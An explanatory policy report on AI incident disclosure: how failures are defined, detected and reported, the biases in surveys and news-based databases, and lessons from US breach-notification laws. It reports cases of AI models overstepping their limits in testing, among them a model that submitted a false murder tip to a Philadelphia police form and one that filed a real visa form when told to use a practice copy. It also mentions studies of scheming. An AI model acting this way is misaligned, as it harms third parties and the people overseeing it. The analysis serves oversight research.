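# Designing AI incident disclosure rules that produce reliable data on failures

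## What would make data on AI failures reliable?

AI incident disclosure means reporting failures in AI systems to people outside the company that built or ran them, whether regulators, the people affected, or the public. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had systems for this, and AI is only beginning to get them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had reporting mandates as of July 2025 for general-purpose AI (systems such as large language models, which are used for many different tasks). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report certain events. In October 2026, three US federal agencies added voluntary guidance.

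Officials, researchers and insurers hope to use incident reports to learn how often AI systems fail and why. Whether they succeed depends on how incidents come to be reported. A regulator who receives forty reports in a year knows of about forty failures, but she can't tell from the reports alone how many others occurred or what kind they were.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior or failure caused harm or breached the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a condition that exists before any event, such as a test environment with an unintended connection to the internet, even if no model ever uses the connection. The standards agency NIST has proposed distinguishing between harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI and attacks that compromise the AI system itself.

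A disclosure regime is the set of rules on who must report what, to whom, when, in what form and with what protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, lists four necessary choices in designing any such regime: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports.

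A small event from 2026 shows that the first of those choices is harder than it looks. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as someone who might know about a case, and submitted it. The tip landed in spam and never reached the center that vets such tips, and police found no sign of a breach of their systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

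*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several current definitions of an AI incident. The federal definitions come from the October guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The verdicts in the last column are interpretations of how each definition applies to the facts, and no authority has ruled on them.

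| Definition | What the event must involve | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | Outside |
| Critical safety incident, California | Specified deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Outside: the model misled the police, not its developer |
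| AI incident, OECD | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Probably outside |
| Incident, AI Incident Database (a public, crowdsourced collection) | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Arguably inside, as near harm |
| Incident, AIAAIC Repository (another public collection) | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Arguable, and only from October 9, when the event became public |
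| Control incident, NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits or oversight | Arguable |
| Near miss, Wei and Heim | An event that could have caused harm but did not | Inside |

The federal entry depends on how the words "significant" and "uninstructed" are read. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on web pages, but nobody had told it to give false information to the police. The definition also covers implicit limits, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". Both points favor counting the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) tests the same definition on a clearer case, in which a model told to fill in a practice copy of a visa form found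 the real form and submitted that instead.

A definition that depends on harm also classifies failures partly by luck. In this case, the tip went to a spam folder that the developer did not control. If it had reached a detective who spent a week on it, the event would have counted as harm instead of a near miss, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

### Four uses, four kinds of data

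People want incident reports for at least four purposes, and a report that serves one can be useless for another.

Emergency warnings must be fast. The recipient needs to know what happened and what to do about it, but can tolerate gaps and early mistakes. A single report is enough if it reaches the right person in time. Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after a severe AI incident is discovered, followed by amendments as the investigation proceeds.

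Reports used for learning, by contrast, can be filed a few weeks later but need to detail what instructions the system had, what tools it could use, which safeguard failed and which one held. Events that caused no harm are as instructive as harmful ones. Hoefer argues that, over time, a body of such reports can reveal which control failures recur and which alarming behaviors rarely progress toward harm. The collection does not have to be complete, because one well-investigated case can change how engineers build a system if the people who wrote it up were candid.

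Accountability makes candor harder. To hold a company responsible, a regulator or court needs names, dates and evidence of what the company knew and when. A frank account of a failure contains the same information, so an engineer who writes one to help others learn may be giving a plaintiff evidence against the company. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, note that systems serving both accountability and learning are rare because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs.

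Statistics, the fourth use, requires only the type, date and severity of each event and the system involved. But it also requires knowledge of the events that nobody reported. Without that, a statistician cannot tell whether failures are becoming more common or whether one product fails more than another. Bommasani and colleagues call adverse event reporting a critical first step toward using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation, but they add that it complements randomized trials and large-scale studies and does not replace them.

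### From event to record

A failure becomes a public record in five steps: the event occurs, someone detects it, someone recognizes it as reportable, the company reports it, and the recipient publishes it. Events drop out at every step. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes much the same path as a funnel of six filters, whose biases "compound multiplicatively". The paper covers public databases, but the same logic applies to a regulator's files.

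Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on September 28, 72 days after the event. It told the police nine days later and published its account two days after that. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A tighter deadline running from discovery could have shortened the delay in telling the police by at most nine days.

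Detection is a weak point more generally. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Developers can't observe some harms at all. For example, a company may see its model give dangerous assistance but never find out what the user did next.

Companies can also fail to recognize an incident they have detected. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation criteria on ten incidents and found that harms which build up slowly were among the hardest to catch. Their examples include the non-consensual deepfake images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image alone might rate as minor or moderate, but the combined harm was severe. Under rules that assess one event at a time, a company could detect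 every image and conclude that none met the threshold.

Reliable data also depends on whether people report failures. A legal duty to report helps, but Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. Publication can also lead companies to leave out information. Anthropic, for example, withheld the names of the affected organizations and some detail about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organizations' systems.

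Leaving publication aside, the path reduces to a short formula:

expected reports = events × probability of detection × probability of reporting once detected

The last term combines recognition with the decision to report. Suppose two laboratories have the following records over a year.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 200 |
| Probability of detection | 90% | 40% |
| Events detected | 90 | 80 |
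| Probability of reporting once detected | 80% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 72 | 40 |
| Share of all events reported | 72% | 20% |

Lab B has twice as many failures and a little over half as many reports. A journalist, customer or legislator who sees only the reports will conclude that Lab B is the safer company. These numbers are invented, but real counts can be biased in the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, lists investment in detection among the biases in the counts that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

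Comparisons over time are misleading for the same reason. If Lab B buys better monitoring and raises its detection rate to 80%, it will file 80 reports the next year and appear to have become twice as dangerous. If it also halves its failures, it will file 40 again, hiding a large improvement. If penalties or bad press depend on the raw count, both companies have a reason to look less hard for failures.

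If Lab B's 40 reported events were known to be 20% of its total, dividing 40 by 0.2 would give the full count of 200. But the lab does not know what share of its failures it detects, because it would have to count the ones it missed. Estimating that share requires evidence from outside the reports.

### Under-reporting and selection bias

Under-reporting is the gap between the events that occurred and those that someone reported, which is 28 events at Lab A and 160 at Lab B. If every kind of event were equally likely to go unreported, the total would be too low, but the mix of causes and severities in the reports would still resemble the real one.

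Selection bias arises when reported events differ systematically from unreported ones. Suppose a company has 100 failures, 20 dramatic and 80 quiet. If 90% of the dramatic failures and 10% of the quiet ones are reported, the regulator receives 18 dramatic reports and 8 quiet ones. Dramatic failures then make up 69% of the reports but only 20% of all failures. If stricter enforcement brings in only the two missing dramatic cases, the regulator has more reports, but the dramatic share rises to 71%, slightly further from the true figure.

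There are good reasons to expect this kind of skew in data on AI incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the events most likely to enter public databases are sudden, novel and clearly AI-related, with vocal, English-speaking victims. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected cases of AI misbehavior from posts on the social network X, describes its likely contributors as technically literate people who aren't bound by confidentiality rules. Professional developers may see the most cases, but they often can't share transcripts. Mandatory reporting would draw on different people and so have a different skew, for instance toward the kinds of incidents named in its legal definition.

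### Five tests of reliable data

The formula and its failures suggest five things to ask of any collection of incident reports.

**Coverage** is the share of events that are reported, which is 72% for Lab A and 20% for Lab B. High coverage is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, with at least ten other reporting systems supplementing the main one. For the AI behaviors it studied, *Scheming in the wild* concludes that nobody can determine how many events go unreported without the developers' internal monitoring data.

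**Known selection** means knowing how coverage varies between kinds of event, companies and reporters. It can matter more than coverage itself. Suppose 70% of events are reported, and a fifth of those involve a particular failure. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the failure's true share of all events could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. This range widens as the unreported fraction grows, a point that *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes about estimates from incident databases. A smaller dataset with a well-understood skew may support a narrower range.

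**Comparable definitions** are necessary for adding two counts together. The same Philadelphia tip would appear in some of the collections above but not others. The unit of counting matters too. The model in the visa case filed 20 applications, which could be one incident or twenty, and Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures among the field's open problems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of AI agent failures, gives a coordinated malware campaign one record however many victims it had. That rule is defensible, but the resulting count does not measure how many people were affected.

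**Accurate content** means that the report is true and that someone can check it. Philadelphia's police were able to check Anthropic's notification because they found the submission in the tip site's own records. Many events inside a developer's systems leave no outside trace, so the developer's logs may be the only evidence. Dates need particular care because databases typically file an incident under the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out. If a report gives both dates, an analyst can tell whether a rise in reports reflects more incidents that month or a backlog of earlier ones.

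**A denominator** is the amount of use, such as agent runs or hours, that turns a count into a rate. It has to match the events being counted. Failures in security testing, for example, should be divided by security test runs, such as the more than 141,000 evaluation records that Anthropic reviewed for the disclosure described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Adding a denominator can reverse a ranking. If Lab A had 100 failures in one million agent runs and Lab B had 200 in four million, Lab B has more failures but a lower true rate, 50 per million against Lab A's 100. But a denominator does not correct for poor coverage. If the rates are calculated from reported failures, they are 10 per million for Lab B and 72 for Lab A, so Lab B appears about seven times as safe per run when it is only twice as safe.

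## Why do vendor surveys and news-based databases give a distorted picture?

Estimating how many AI failures go unreported requires outside evidence. Security companies publish surveys of businesses, and volunteers, researchers and the OECD collect cases from the news. Both sources include failures that no regulator has heard about, but neither has a known relationship to the total number of failures, for different reasons.

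### A few answers decide the total

Researchers identified the problems with such surveys long before anyone surveyed companies about AI. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined estimates of what cybercrime costs. Surveyors usually produce these by asking a sample of people what they lost, averaging the answers and multiplying by the population.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate total losses among 200 million, and one respondent falsely claims to have lost $50,000. That answer raises the average loss by $50 per person, which adds $10 billion to the estimated total.

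In an opinion poll, one false answer in 1,000 moves the result by a tenth of a percentage point. In a survey of losses, the effect of one false answer has no such limit. Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but overstate it by any amount. The errors therefore don't cancel out, and Florêncio and Herley conclude that they always push the estimate upward.

Surveys of sexual behavior show how a few extreme answers can distort an average, because the answers can be checked against each other. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, both sexes must have the same average number of opposite-sex partners, but men report three to nine times as many as women do. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim 100 or 200 partners. It almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20.

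Cybercrime losses are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few victims suffer most of the damage. Under the Pareto distribution, a standard model for such quantities, the top fraction P of the population holds this share of the total:

share = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

A lower α means more concentration. For US household wealth, α is about 2.32, so the top 1% hold about 33% of the wealth and the top 5% about 48%. Several of the cybercrime surveys that Florêncio and Herley examined show losses at least that concentrated. Victims are also rare. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate comes from only 20 people, and one of them can be expected to account for about half of it.

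A heavy tail can also make an estimate too low. The richest 0.01% of households hold 11% of the wealth, but a random sample of 1,000 households has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them, so most samples miss that wealth. "Always upward" fairly describes the effect of false answers, but the estimate as a whole is better described as unstable.

The US Federal Trade Commission's figures for identity theft show how unstable survey estimates can be. The agency's estimate fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. In the 2006 survey, it excluded two of nearly 5,000 responses, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and brought the 2006 total to about $53 billion, in line with the other two years.

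A survey that counts AI incidents instead of dollars avoids the heavy tail, because each incident counts once, but the rarity of incidents can still distort its results. Florêncio and Herley show that the measured rate of a rare event is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of victims' response rate to everyone else's. If companies that had an AI incident are five times as likely to answer as other companies, the measured rate will be about five times the true rate, and if their lawyers tell them not to answer, it will be a fraction of the true rate.

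Mistaken answers distort a survey more when the event is rare. Suppose 1% of companies had an AI incident, and 2% of the others mistook an ordinary software fault for one. About two-thirds of the incidents in the survey would then be false. A larger sample would not help, because the share of false incidents would stay about the same.

### The price of a lost record

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, has studied the cost of data breaches every year since 2005, and IBM now sponsors and publishes the results. One of the study's best-known figures was the average cost per lost record. Ponemon divided the total losses of the companies in its sample by the number of records they had lost. For US companies this gave $188 in the 2013 report ($292 million divided by 1.55 million records) and $201 in the 2014 report.

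Jay Jacobs, a data analyst, tested how well the flat price per lost record predicts the cost of a breach. Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach* reports that multiplying each company's lost records by that price explained 13% of the variation in cost in the 2013 data and 2% in the 2014 data. For comparison, Jacobs found that height alone explains about 25% of the variation in people's weight.

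A straight-line model fitted better, with a fixed cost of $2.3 million plus $107 per record for 2013, and $2.9 million plus $103 per record for 2014. The cost of each additional record therefore fell slightly while Ponemon's published price rose by $13, though the difference between the two years was too small to distinguish from chance. Jacobs's best model, which used logarithms, still missed the real cost by an average of $2.4 million, compared with $2.7 million for the flat price, so the number of lost records is a poor guide to cost under any of these formulas.

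Verizon, where Jacobs worked, publishes its own breach report and advised companies not to rely on cost per record, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Measure Data Breach Costs?* In reply, Ponemon Institute (2015) pointed out that Verizon had based its cost analysis on 191 insurance claims. Claims cover only direct costs, whereas Ponemon asks companies about hundreds of cost categories, including indirect ones. The objection is fair because an insurance claim may not include the customers a company loses after a breach. Ponemon also noted that its estimate of total cost fell within Verizon's range.

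The reply also criticized Verizon's use of regression because the data did not come from "a scientific sample". But if the sample is too unrepresentative to support a regression, it also can't support Ponemon's per-record price, which other companies apply to their own records.

The choice of events can affect a cost estimate more than the formula does. Anderson's *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates* reports that Sasha Romanosky of the think tank RAND analyzed more than 12,000 security incidents from 2005 to 2015 and found an average cost of about $200,000. Ponemon's average at the time was about $4 million, twenty times as much. Both figures could be right for the events they cover. Ponemon excludes very small and very large breaches, and its 2025 sample ran from 2,960 to 113,620 records. These exclusions keep extreme values from distorting the average, but they also limit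 it to mid-sized breaches.

Even within that range, a single price is a poor estimate. Cyentia's *Exaggeration per record* calculates that using one produces an error of 100% or more about 74% of the time. It recommends instead publishing the median and an extreme value, such as the 95th percentile.

### IBM's 97%

The Ponemon study first asked about the security of companies' own AI systems in 2025. One widely repeated result was that 97% of organizations with an AI-related breach had lacked proper access controls, the rules on who can use a system and what they can do with it. Even IBM's own publications word this result differently. The summary of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) applies the 97% to breaches, while the detailed findings apply it to organizations. IBM (2025) left out the word "proper" in a bullet point of its press release, which made the organizations seem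 to have no AI access controls.

Ponemon recruited 600 organizations for the study, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It chose them to resemble the samples of earlier years in industry, headcount, location and size of breach. Its researchers interviewed 3,470 people who knew about the breaches. Of the 600 organizations, 13%, or about 78, reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, so the 97% represents about 76 organizations.

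Another 8%, about 48 organizations, did not know whether their breach had involved AI. In the extreme case that all 48 had suffered an AI breach despite having proper controls, the share of organizations with AI breaches that lacked those controls would fall from 97% to 60%.

IBM acknowledges the limits of its sample only at the end of the report. It states that its sampling methods "weren't scientific", so margins of error do not apply. The researchers did not test whether the organizations that declined to take part differed from those that did. They also believe the sample includes too many organizations with mature security programs.

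The study has a more basic gap, which is the lack of a comparison group. IBM claimed in its press release that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached". Checking that claim requires knowing how many organizations without a breach also lacked controls, and the study did not include any. If a share p of all organizations that use AI lack proper controls, then going without them multiplies the risk of an AI breach by:

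(0.97 ÷ p) ÷ (0.03 ÷ (1 − p))

| Share of all AI-using organizations that lack controls | Risk of an AI breach without controls, compared with the risk with them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 times as high |
| 90% | 3.6 times as high |
| 97% | The same |
| 99% | One-third as high |

The 97% figure is consistent with every row. It could mean that access controls prevent nearly all AI breaches, or that hardly anyone had them in 2025.

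The 2026 edition comes a little closer to a comparison. It again covered only breached organizations, 602 in total. According to Emerging Europe's article *Policy without control*, 21% reported an AI-related breach, 92% of that group lacked proper access controls, and 40% of all 602 applied access controls to their AI models and data. These figures imply that about 126 organizations reported an AI breach, roughly 10 of which had controls, and that about 231 of the other 476 had controls.

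The gap between 8% and 49% is large, and it is better evidence than the 2025 report offered that access controls make a difference, though it is still hard to say how much. The two figures may come from differently worded questions, and every organization in the comparison group had suffered some other kind of breach. Hindsight could also explain part of the gap. A company breached through its AI system has good reason to say its controls were not proper, while a company with identical controls and no AI breach may think they are fine. A researcher could avoid this by recording each company's controls before any breach occurs.

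The rise from 13% to 21% is also ambiguous. Ponemon draws a different sample each year, and the percentage is a share of breached organizations. It could have gone up because AI breaches became more common, more companies used AI, or other breaches became rarer.

Some of the figures changed meaning as other publications repeated them. Emerging Europe gives 68% as the share of all breached organizations that lacked AI governance policies. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, applies the same 68% to the much smaller group that had an AI incident. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the average breach now costs $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. IBM (2026) gives both numbers for 2026, with $4.99 million as the average for all breaches and $6 million as the average for malicious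 breaches in which the attackers used AI. Joos's *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (2026) repeats the 92% accurately but gives no figure for companies without such breaches.

IBM sells the kinds of security products that these findings favor. That doesn't make the data wrong, as Emerging Europe notes, but a vendor has little incentive to pay for a comparison group that might make its headline number less alarming.

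### How a failure gets into a public database

A failure generally enters a public database only if it comes to the attention of someone who is willing to publicize it and who knows or suspects that AI was involved. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began building in 2018, takes submissions from the public, and its editors decide which to accept. They group all reports about one event into a single incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The AIAAIC Repository also depends on events becoming public, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers its cases from news coverage.

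Some harms pass this filter much more easily than others. Deepfakes account for roughly a quarter of the AI Incident Database, with 296 incidents up to September 2025. People usually make them to be seen, and a victim or journalist can often recognize one. But someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm may never find out that an algorithm was involved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which McGregor co-wrote, acknowledges that the database contains too few minor events and too many high-profile ones.

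As noted earlier, victims in news-based databases tend to be vocal and English-speaking, which suggests that these databases are more likely to miss failures in countries with few technology reporters or in languages the editors don't read. To correct this, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends regional centers that would train local investigators and offer anonymous ways to report. Until something similar exists, the geographic distribution of entries will partly reflect where journalists write about AI.

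Companies could fill many of these gaps, since they know the most about their own failures. But *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incident data has not formed after eight years. The main reason McGregor gives for companies' silence is that a written record of harms could be used against them in court. The database therefore mostly contains failures that outsiders could see.

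McGregor also writes that the database "still constantly refines" its criteria for accepting entries. That is sensible for a young field, but it makes comparisons over time harder, because a change in the criteria alone can change the count. The same article calls the database the world's "standard measure" of real-world AI harms. This is hard to reconcile with the paper McGregor co-wrote, which cautions that its analysis describes patterns of reporting rather than true incident rates.

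### Testing news counts against crash reports

Most AI harms have no independent count to check a database against, but self-driving cars are an exception. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses these records to test how well the AI Incident Database tracks what happens on the road.

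The news-based database tracks the state's self-driving collision records very poorly. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. News reports often appear late, so the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

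The researchers then asked whether the database could at least reveal the general state of the problem. Public-health agencies do something similar when they declare that a disease is spreading or has become endemic, even though they know their case counts are incomplete. The paper defines six phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated", and uses the same rules to assign a phase to each month in both series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

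κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The database contained no incidents in 54% of the months, although the state received at least one collision report every month.

The test is somewhat harsh, because some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two sources count. The state's records include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, while the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising. But anyone who uses the database to judge whether self-driving cars are getting safer faces the same mismatch, usually without a second source to reveal it. The paper also gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, although the dates it states span 74.

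The earlier formula for expected reports also fits a news-based database, once the number of events is split into a failure rate and an amount of use:

entries = failures per use × amount of use × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose an AI product comes to fail half as often per use, people use it twice as much, and the press becomes twice as likely to report each failure. The number of failures stays the same, but the number of entries in a news-based database doubles.

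*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to separate these factors for deepfakes, where no official count exists. It approximates the amount of use by the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools, with older bookmarks counting for less, and measures public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but after these adjustments the increase began in March 2022 and never reversed.

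The researchers found the same general pattern, a quiet period followed by a lasting rise, when they varied their assumptions. The adjustment itself is open to question, however. Bookmarks measure developers' interest in a tool, not how often people use it to deceive someone. Searches are meant to measure attention, but real incidents also cause people to search, so subtracting the effect of searches may remove part of a real increase along with the publicity.

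The databases can also prompt press coverage. In early 2026 a blog post by the AI Incident Database stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian article with a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" attributed the finding to a study. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats this as a warning about how much authority people give to an informal post, while McGregor's later article lists the same coverage among the database's achievements. Such stories encourage reporters to look for more cases, which can then become new entries.

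### What the two sources are good for

A single well-documented case shows that a kind of failure is possible, no matter how many cases go unreported. The AI Incident Database has recorded a camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a license plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide, and people who used deepfaked faces to get past banks' identity checks. Developers could review such cases before releasing similar products, and regulators could use them to check whether a proposed definition of a reportable incident leaves out harms that have already occurred.

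Expert readers can get more from the entries than the monthly totals suggest. Using only the database, the self-driving study identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022, and the 2023 crash after which Cruise left the market. The study reports that these events pointed to two of the most important shifts in the state's crash records. The researchers had already analyzed those records, so this wasn't a blind test. But it suggests that someone who knows the industry can learn from the entries when a technology spread or a company withdrew, even if the number of entries is misleading.

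Surveys are also useful because they reach failures that never made the news. Ponemon promises participants confidentiality and does not record the names of their organizations, so people can describe breaches they would not discuss publicly. In the 2025 study, 19% of breached organizations learned of the breach from the attacker, which is a reason to doubt that companies' own monitoring catches everything. In 2026, the most common AI-related breaches came through connected software, such as plug-ins, and through badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. These percentages describe only about 126 organizations and may not hold elsewhere, but they give investigators a reason to examine the software around an AI model as well as the model itself.

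Neither source can show that a kind of failure is rare, because an empty category may mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody who noticed had a reason to tell anyone. The public-health framework's first phase is named "no evidenced occurrence" for this reason.

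## What have state breach-notification laws shown about compulsory reporting?

Surveys and news reports depend on people choosing to speak, but governments can make reporting compulsory. US states have done this for data breaches, starting with California in 2003. By 2018, all 50 states and the District of Columbia had such laws. They adopted different rules in different years, so researchers can compare states and estimate which rules lead to more breaches being disclosed.

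### How the laws work

A breach-notification law requires an organization to tell people, and often a regulator, when it has exposed their personal data. Personal data usually means a name together with a Social Security number, driver's license number or financial account number. Which law applies depends on where the affected people live. A retailer in Oregon that loses a Californian's data must follow California's law, and a company with customers across the country may have to follow 51 laws after one breach.

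Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the laws enacted by January 1, 2026, shows how much they still differ. Twenty-four states (counting the District of Columbia) explicitly cover medical information, 22 cover biometric data such as fingerprints, and only nine cover paper records. Many laws exempt encrypted data. Many also contain a risk-of-harm exemption, which lets a company withhold notice if it investigates and concludes that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. California and Wyoming differ widely on most of these points.

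| | California | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-of-harm exemption | No | Yes: notice is due only if misuse has occurred or is reasonably likely |
| Deadline for telling people | 30 days | "Without unreasonable delay" |
| Notice to the attorney general | Yes, above a threshold of 500 residents | No |
| Can individuals sue over a missing notice? | Yes | No |

Thirty-six states require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency. The duty often applies only when a breach affects a minimum number of the state's residents, commonly 500 or 1,000, so a large breach spread across several states can go unreported to state officials. A company that exposes the data of 4,000 people, 400 in each of ten states with a 500-resident threshold, has to notify all 4,000 but doesn't have to tell any attorney general.

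Only 20 states set a deadline in days for telling the people affected: 30 days in five states, 45 in ten and 60 in five. The others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". Although 36 states collect breach reports, only 21 publish them in a searchable form. Reports from banks are another gap, because 42 states exempt financial institutions that comply with a federal privacy law, and the federal regulators who receive the banks' reports do not publish them.

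### What 445 letters left out

A law can require organizations to notify consumers of a breach without ensuring that the notices are informative. Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, analyzed 445 letters that organizations sent to consumers in 2014. The letters came from California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont, the four states whose attorneys general published such letters that year.

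Only 166 of the letters (37%) gave both the date of the breach and the date the organization discovered it, and 70 gave neither. At the time, only four states required letters to include the date of the breach. Without both dates, a reader can't tell whether a letter was late because the organization was slow to discover the breach or slow to disclose it.

Where dates were available, most of the delay came before discovery. Organizations took an average of 113 days to detect a breach and another 38 days to send a notification letter. Detection took about 18 days for lost or stolen devices and papers, 158 for hacking and 250 for breaches by insiders. These averages understate detection times across all breaches because they exclude breaches that were never discovered.

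Measured compliance with a deadline also depends on which date the count starts from. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse calculates that only about 10% of California's notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met the state's new 30-day limit. But it appears to count from the date of the breach, whereas the limit runs from discovery, so the true share is probably higher. Bisogni counted from discovery and found that 47% of the 2014 letters had gone out within 30 days.

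None of the 445 letters told consumers how many records the breach had exposed, although companies often gave the number to the attorney general at about the same time. About 30% of the letters were reassuring in tone, using phrases such as "we have no reason to believe" that anyone had misused the data, and only 10% sounded alarming. Companies were more reassuring when the fault was more clearly their own. 45% of letters were reassuring when an organization had disclosed data by mistake, compared with 18% when hackers had broken in.

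### How many breaches stay hidden?

The four states that published breach-notification letters had about 15% of the US population, but their 445 letters equaled 57% of the 783 breaches that the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit, listed nationwide in 2014. Bisogni took this as a sign that many breaches in other states never became public.

The 57% compares two separate counts, because some of the letters did not appear on the Center's list. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) found 311 of the letters on the list, about 40% of its 783 entries. This 40% is the share of publicly known breaches for which one of the four states had published a letter, not the share of all breaches that companies reported.

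Comparing the 40% with the states' 15% of the population also exaggerates how much is missing elsewhere. A national company that loses customer data will write to its Californian customers even if it is based in another state, and California will publish the letter. Of the 445 letters, 154 went to more than one of the four states.

Local businesses offer a fairer comparison. About 15% of the letters, or roughly 67, came from gyms, clinics and similar businesses whose customers probably lived in one state. At the same rate per resident, the whole country would have had about 445 such breaches, including nearly 380 outside the four states. The Center's list had only 472 entries without a matching letter, and those also had to include every larger breach that the four states had missed. This rough calculation suggests that small local breaches were the most likely to stay hidden.

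Bisogni and colleagues made a more formal estimate from the differences between state laws. They grouped 1,502 breaches that the Center had listed for 2014 and 2015 by state, year and sector, such as education or medicine. They assumed that organizations in the same sector were equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. Under that assumption, states with fewer known breaches per organization must have more that remain unknown, and a regression can estimate how much of the difference is associated with each feature of the law.

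| Feature of the state's law | Known breaches, compared with states without it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives notices and publishes them | 43% more | 7% to 93% more |
| Attorney general receives notices but does not publish them | 5% more | 14% fewer to 28% more |
| Companies must also tell credit agencies | 34% more | 11% to 61% more |
| Risk-of-harm exemption | 21% fewer | 3% to 35% fewer |
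| Cap on penalties | 5% fewer | 20% fewer to 12% more |
| Individuals can sue | 13% more | 6% fewer to 35% more |

The researchers used these figures to predict that 1,264 breaches would have become known in 2015 if every state had published its notices, required companies to tell credit agencies and abolished the risk-of-harm exemption. In fact 781 became known, about 62% of the predicted number. The paper gives the difference as "more than 500" a year, but it is 483.

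The estimate of hidden breaches leaves out those that companies never detected and those they would conceal under any law. It also depends on the state the Center recorded for each breach, which was usually where the company had its headquarters rather than where the victims lived.

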